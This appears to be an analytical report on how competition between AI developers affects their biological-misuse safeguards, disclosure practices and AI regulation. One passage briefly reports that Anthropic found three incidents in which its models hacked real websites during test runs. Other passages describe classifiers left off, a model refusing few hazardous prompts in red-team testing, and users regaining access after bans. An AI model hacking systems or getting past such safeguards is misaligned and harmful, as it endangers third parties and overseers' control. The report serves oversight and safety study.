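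The sacrifice may be smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic did not stop its research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic also has an experimental rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The group estimates that keeping to this rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

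Anthropic had reasons besides safety to announce the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public. Amodei used the same essay to promote his proposals for AI legislation. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One day's share price can move for many reasons, but if the announcement caused the rise, investors did not regard the delay as a serious commercial loss, and some may have seen caution as an advantage.

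Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause will last until the company has better systems for flagging harmful use, according to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). Such systems include the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests, so this pause is more relevant to biology than the training delay is. It had lasted only a few days by early December, and how much Anthropic loses by it will depend on how long it continues and what rivals release meanwhile.

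### Biology at Fable 5's launch

Anthropic gave the strongest example of caution about biology when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and blocked nearly all biology questions. Scientists could switch to rival models that refused less, so a company trying only to win customers would not have done this.

But Anthropic was unwilling to delay the launch to build a more precise classifier. Competition may therefore have influenced the launch date, while concern about misuse determined how strict the block was. If so, the pressure to launch quickly made the safeguard less precise but not weaker.

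Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August after complaints. The company may have been conceding to customers, or it may have been replacing a rushed safeguard with a better one. Outsiders can't tell which without a published rate of missed requests.

BioTIER provides some evidence of outcomes. In SecureBio's July retest, OpenAI's and xAI's models refused fewer hazardous prompts than a few weeks earlier, Google's refused far more, and Anthropic's hardly changed. All four companies competed in much the same market, so competition did not push all their safeguards in the same direction.

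The table grades the main pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Subject | What it shows | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause about rivals | AI in general, including biology | Motive | A rival's release reduces the value of withholding a model |
| Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause | AI in general, including biology | Motive and behaviour | The old rules were too rigid |
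| Reports of shorter testing at OpenAI | AI in general | Behaviour | Automation and experience |
| gpt-oss-120b | AI in general, with biological tests | Behaviour | Little added risk |
| Three-month open-weight lag | AI in general | Outcome of the race, not of caution | Faster progress by open developers, whatever closed ones do |
| Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra release | AI in general | Behaviour | An unreliable product |
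| OpenAI's training pause | AI in general | Behaviour | A serious incident and scarce computing power |
| Anthropic's training delay | AI in general | Behaviour and stated motive | Criticism and political aims |
| Anthropic's release pause | AI in general, including misuse | Behaviour | The same, and fear of blame for misuse |
| Fable 5's biology block | Biology | Behaviour | Fear of blame, and no time to build a precise filter |
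| Changes in BioTIER scores | Biology | Outcome | Technical updates unrelated to rivals |

None of this shows what the companies would have done without rivals. Anthropic might have delayed training by six months instead of six weeks, and OpenAI might have published gpt-oss-120b anyway.

### How researchers could measure the effect

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of competition on biological safeguards. Researchers could start by defining what counts as a competitive shock, such as a rival releasing a model that is clearly better at the biology tasks customers pay for. They could then run a fixed, private set of prompts like BioTIER's on every major developer's models each week.

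Researchers would then compare developers whose models the rival had overtaken with those whose models it had not. Suppose refusals of hazardous prompts fell by six percentage points in the first group over the next two months and by two points in the second. The estimated effect of being overtaken would be a four-point fall, or about 16 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts. They would also need to track refusals of harmless prompts, to tell a more precise classifier from a weaker one.

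Release dates are a problem for this design because companies choose them partly in response to each other. A cleaner test would be a rival leaving the market for a reason unrelated to competition. For example, export controls made Claude Mythos 5 temporarily unavailable in 2026. If competition weakens safeguards, other developers might have become more cautious during that time. But the government's action could also have made them more cautious, so researchers would have to check for a similar change in companies that did not compete with Mythos. BioTIER's July study covered only ten developers, and it could take several years to observe enough of these exits.

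An experiment could quickly test whether competition makes developers less cautious. Researchers could show people who make release decisions the same invented test results for a biological model and ask whether they would release it, require more testing or restrict access. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would also read that a competitor was about to launch a similar product. Comparing the two groups' answers would show how rivalry affects their judgment, although people may act differently when their own company's money is at stake.

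Researchers need a different measure for specialised biological models, because so few of these models have safeguards that competition could weaken. They could record whether developers assess risks before release, exclude hazardous data and publish weights. They could then check whether these choices change after another group releases a similar model. They should distinguish commercial releases from free academic ones. Both make it less useful to withhold a similar model, but a commercial rival is more likely to take a company's customers. If developers become less cautious mainly after commercial releases, competition for sales would be a more likely cause than a fall in marginal risk.

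## What developers disclose about biological risk, and what the law requires

Most of what outsiders know about AI companies' biological safeguards comes from the companies themselves. Each company decides which tests, incidents and failures to publish, so it is hard to tell whether competition, or anything else, is weakening those safeguards.

### Where the information comes from

Companies and outside testers publish four main kinds of document about biological risk.

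| Document | When it appears | Who chooses the content | What readers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Usually with a new model | The developer | Tests of that model and a description of its safeguards |
| Risk report | Every few months | The developer, sometimes after outside review | An assessment of all the company's models and safeguards together |
| Threat report | After the developer catches people misusing its models | The developer | Selected cases |
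| Outside tester's report | Before or after launch | The tester, though the developer controls early access | Independent results for the versions tested |

A developer can choose flattering comparisons for its own documents. In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI said the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and could become more cautious with users the company had flagged as potentially high risk. Readers can't tell from this how many dangerous users the company fails to flag.

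Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the current version of the company's safety policy. It assesses every Claude model, including those that only staff use, and examines security and safeguards as well as the models' abilities. For each danger, Anthropic estimates how much risk it adds to what other developers already pose, and how much risk there would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does.

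Publishing risk estimates also lets outsiders dispute them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) examines the company's August figures for a new biological weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic put the chance that each capable group attempts to make one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that the weapon is then used or accidentally released at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. For ten such groups, the total is roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the overall range that thezvi quotes. He thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release.

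### Why text is missing

Anthropic (2025) removed text from a pilot risk report if it was an information hazard that could directly help people misuse AI, or if it was commercially sensitive and publishing it would not benefit the public enough to justify the harm to the company. Companies may also withhold details for legal reasons or to protect people, such as a scientist they suspect of wrongdoing but cannot prove did anything wrong.

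Outsiders often can't tell why a company removed information, because the same fact can be sensitive in several ways. Suppose a company knows how often its biology classifier misses a dangerous request. An attacker could use that number to decide whether to keep trying, a rival could use it in advertising, and a lawyer could use it in court. The company could truthfully cite security even if it cared mainly about lawsuits. Explaining the removal in detail might also reveal what the company wanted to hide.

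Anthropic's February report contains an appendix titled only "[Appendix redacted]". It comes between descriptions of the company's protection levels and of how it guards its model weights, so security is a plausible reason for the redaction, but the title does not give a reason. Readers can at least see that something is missing, whereas they would not know to ask about an incident that a company left out altogether.

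An outside reviewer who sees the full text can help. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic showed all the removed text to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the removals were appropriate. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers read five passages missing from the public version of the February report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. That review concerned the automation of AI research. Reviewing biological passages the same way would require people who can recognise a real hazard and keep it secret, and who do not depend on the company for income.

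### The classifiers that were off for 11 months

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its second report of this kind, the August *Risk Report* (2026), which revealed a large gap in the company's biological safeguards. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers had not run on the platforms where paid contractors talk to Claude and judge its answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

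An internal setting had disabled both blocking and logging, so the usual reviewers never saw the traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even relatively unskilled people seeking a known weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have been hired before April 2026.

The company then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing, which left 62. That small number is somewhat reassuring, but Sonnet 5 may have missed some harmful conversations, particularly any that a skilled person had disguised as innocent.

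Anthropic published its February report while the classifiers were still off for these contractors. In it, the company listed manual vetting of people exempt from the classifiers among its protections, and rated the risk of its models helping someone make a known chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible". If the company didn't know about the gap, it made an honest mistake, but readers had no way to discover the gap themselves. Testing the public version of Claude would have shown the classifiers working, and a system card would probably have missed the problem too, because the fault was in how one platform connected to the model.

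The August report rated the biological risk as low but not negligible. Anthropic's main worry was that other gaps like this one might exist, which thezvi considers the right concern. The report also described a smaller incident in which a few contractors obtained unrestricted access to an advanced model. Anthropic reviewed those logs too and judged the risk low.

The report moderately improved thezvi's opinion of Anthropic. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to publish them all, though he added that this assumed it was not hiding anything worse. Nobody outside the company can verify that assumption. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

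### Five cases without names

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases of scientists whose work with Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Three cases involved viruses and two involved toxins. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published this kind of evidence before.

Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, saying that the people involved were working scientists, that it did not claim they intended harm, and that identifying them could put them in danger. It also said it was withholding the specific biological agents and techniques, although the text names several viruses. The explanation is unusually clear for a redaction, but a reader still can't tell exactly which kinds of detail the company withheld.

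The safeguards had mixed results in these cases. In the first, the classifier blocked the dangerous requests and Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operators regained access within days. In the second, the safeguards confined a researcher to the company's weakest models, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The classifier barely interfered with the two toxin projects because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were specialists studying new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons.

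Anthropic concluded from these cases that classifiers can't separate good and bad intentions in highly technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The argument holds for these cases, but Anthropic chose which ones to publish. The argument also favours a product it had just launched, the Life Sciences Verification Program.

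Experts interpreted the report very differently. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed it before publication, called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that nobody could tell from the report whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The viruses already make people ill, and armies study them to protect their own troops. The researchers may have hidden their identities to keep weapons work secret, or because they wanted tools that scientists in other countries can use.

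Koblentz said he would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding and their institutions' affiliations, all of which Anthropic removed. The company had good reasons for this, and it gave information to governments privately, but the public has to take its interpretation largely on trust.

The report also gives too little information to estimate how common such work is. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. The company did not say how many did, as Gounder points out, and two such efforts would suggest a quite different problem from 15.

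### A weakness corrected before launch

An outside tester can find problems that a developer has missed, provided it gets access early enough for the developer to act. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) documents the timetable of its work on the OpenAI model.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio received access |
| 30 October | It sent OpenAI preliminary findings |
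| 6 November | OpenAI provided updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivered its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI launched the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio published its findings |

OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the same model, including one with the biology classifiers turned off and one with no biological safeguards, which let SecureBio check each layer of protection separately. With the classifiers off, the first version of the model refused only about 2% of requests in one category of hazardous tasks, while earlier models had refused all of them under the same condition. SecureBio reported this, and the updated version refused every request.

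Versions with the full public safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have noticed the flaw. But if someone gets past a classifier, or a developer turns it off for trusted customers, the model's own refusals become the main protection.

The test led to a correction within a week, which is better evidence of its usefulness than a favourable score would be. The updated version then passed the same test, but that doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the underlying cause, because a model can learn to refuse one kind of request without becoming more careful about similar ones. SecureBio's final report also came only four days before the launch, so a serious problem found at the end would have forced OpenAI to choose between delaying the launch and releasing the model with a known risk.

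SecureBio chose its own methods and compared its work with a published standard for independent assessments, but OpenAI controlled when testing began and which versions were available. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the earlier model refused 66% of high-risk prompts. In the same report, the testers thanked OpenAI for "the opportunity to conduct pre-release testing". A tester that depends on a developer for access has some reason to stay on good terms with it. SecureBio published unflattering results in both cases, which suggests that this pressure has not silenced it.

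### Comparing developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are open about different things. OpenAI gave SecureBio versions of its model without safeguards and accepted public criticism of the results. It also gave SecureBio more time than before, from a week with GPT-5.5 in April 2026 to 18 days between first access and the final report for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic published a 186-page account of its own failings, but without an external review of the whole document. Which company ranks higher depends on whether one values independent testing more than detailed self-reporting.

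Other companies have disclosed less, or disclosed it later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its model card, a shorter document similar to a system card, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. In the meantime, people used both models without the developers' account of the risks. Such delays would matter more for an open-weight model, because its developer could not withdraw it after release.

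In December 2025, companies averaged 40 points out of 100 on Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed which companies and criteria they included, so the fall doesn't precisely measure a change in behaviour. Because the index also covers subjects such as training data and computing power, a company could score well while revealing very little about biology.

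Even when companies publish results from biological tests, the results are hard to compare. GovAI found that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. One might report how much a model helps novices in a laboratory exercise, and another its score on a multiple-choice test. Outsiders can get comparable results by running a test such as BioTIER on different developers' public models, but they can't test what happens on a contractor platform or in a vetted customer's account. To compare those, they need developers to report the same things in the same way.

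### What binds everyone

Three sets of rules now apply to several developers at once: a California law, the EU's AI Act and a US executive order.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The fullest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators.

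SB 53 partly addresses unexplained redactions. A company may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and justify removing it, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a passage removed as a security risk was one or was only embarrassing to the company.

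SB 53 requires much less than Anthropic disclosed in August. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days, but most of the law's definitions of such an incident require that someone was hurt, and the others cover events such as a model deceiving its developer. A safeguard that was off for 11 months without known harm would probably not count. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 compliance documents separate from its risk reports, and the law did not require the September report either.

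The EU's AI Act covers models trained with less computing power, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider must assess and reduce that risk, including biological risk, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, and the European Commission uses the Code when judging their other ways of complying.

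This gives the regulator more information than the public gets. Yet GovAI found that providers still have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks, and that the AI Office has limited information about how they respond to worrying findings. GovAI makes nine recommendations, including published tests of safeguards and a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with dangerous work. Some would need new guidance from the Office or a revised Code.

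The American order has less legal force but has had more visible effects. In June 2026, President Trump set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced AI systems for up to 30 days before release. The main concern was cybersecurity. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the order described participation as voluntary and that officials had not finished developing the framework. OpenAI nevertheless limited GPT-5.6 Sol that month to about 20 customers approved by the administration, and a separate directive led Anthropic to take two models offline.

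OpenAI objected to such a process becoming permanent. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Examining a model before release could reveal dangers while the developer can still withhold it. But under the order as reported, the public is not told what examiners tested or found.

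| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code | US order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding | Act binding, Code voluntary | Described as voluntary |
| Information for the public | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Summaries, where needed | None required |
| Information for government | Serious incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Model reports and serious incidents | Access before release |
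| Open-weight models | Covered above the threshold | Covered if they pose systemic risk | Possibly, if advanced enough |
| Specialised biological models | Almost all outside | Almost all outside | Probably outside |

### Why most biological models fall outside

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Act exempts a powerful general-purpose model because its weights are open. The EU waives some paperwork for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk. A developer still has to assess such a model before publishing its weights.

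Specialised biological models mostly escape because they are too small and too narrow. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations needed to train a language model at six times its parameters times the pieces of data it processes. Evo 2 has a similar enough design for a rough estimate. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

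Evo 2's training compute is about 1/45 of California's threshold and between a fifth and a quarter of the EU's. A larger successor could exceed the EU threshold, but the EU's rules would cover it only if it also counted as a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines treat the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text, as an indication that a model is general-purpose, and Evo 2 generates DNA. The EU AI Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

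So the rules cover a chatbot that can explain a biology paper but not a model that can design a genome. Computing power is a reasonable guide to the abilities of general-purpose models, which improve in many areas as they grow, but a poor guide to biological danger, which also depends on the training data. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, quoted by Gounder, complained more broadly that no US government policy requires either frontier models or biological ones to be evaluated for national-security-level biological risks.

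### Whether common duties protect candour

A company that reveals a fault may look worse than a rival that hides the same one. Anthropic's August report led to a headline about 133 million chats with the "bioweapon filters off". The company separately disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. The Office of Rep. Casar then published a follow-up letter asking which models and dates the review covered and whether there had been other incidents. The questions were fair, but a company that had never searched its records would not have received them.

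Fear of such a penalty does not always keep companies quiet. WDBO noted that Anthropic published its September report while planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Informed readers such as thezvi can also reward candour. A company with a weaker reputation for safety might expect harsher treatment and stay silent.

Common duties could change that calculation, because customers have less reason to assume that the honest company is the worst if every company has to report the same kind of fault. Hiding the fault also becomes riskier. In a hypothetical case, announcing a gap would cost a company $50 million in lost business, and hiding it would carry a 10% chance of discovery. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the expected fine for one violation would be at most $100,000, far less than the cost of disclosure. A $1 billion fine would raise the expected cost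 of concealment to $100 million and make disclosure cheaper. The EU Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would reach $1 billion for a company with revenue of about $33 billion. This example leaves out the damage to a company's reputation if the concealment is exposed.

Disclosure law protects a candid company from looking worse than its competitors only on facts that every company must report. A gap like Anthropic's probably falls outside SB 53's definition of an incident, so the next company to find one could lawfully say nothing and leave Anthropic looking uniquely careless. California's rule that companies must follow their own published frameworks also gives them a reason to be vague, because a promise of specific safeguards is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate measures." Regulators would need to specify some of the frameworks' content themselves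 to keep careful companies from becoming vaguer.

Critics of disclosure laws worry that they will mostly produce paperwork. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages, and few customers or legislators will read a report that long from every developer. A short standard table would be more useful and would make reports easier to compare. It would list the share of hazardous requests each safeguard misses, the share of harmless requests it blocks, the number of people exempt from it, and how long any failure lasted before staff noticed. If exact miss rates would help attackers, companies could give them to the regulator and publish only a range.

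The other common objection is that fixed compliance costs favour large firms. A cost of $5 million a year is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. SB 53's revenue threshold largely avoids this problem for start-ups. But a small university group can publish the weights of a risky biological model without earning anything, so a law that exempts developers with low revenue will miss some of those who matter most for biological risk.

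A much lighter duty would make sense for those groups, which seldom document a risk assessment before release. Funders could require a brief assessment from every group that plans to publish weights, and pay for expert review of the few models that raise concern. Most groups would need an afternoon to complete the assessment, and would do it while they could still decide to keep the weights private.
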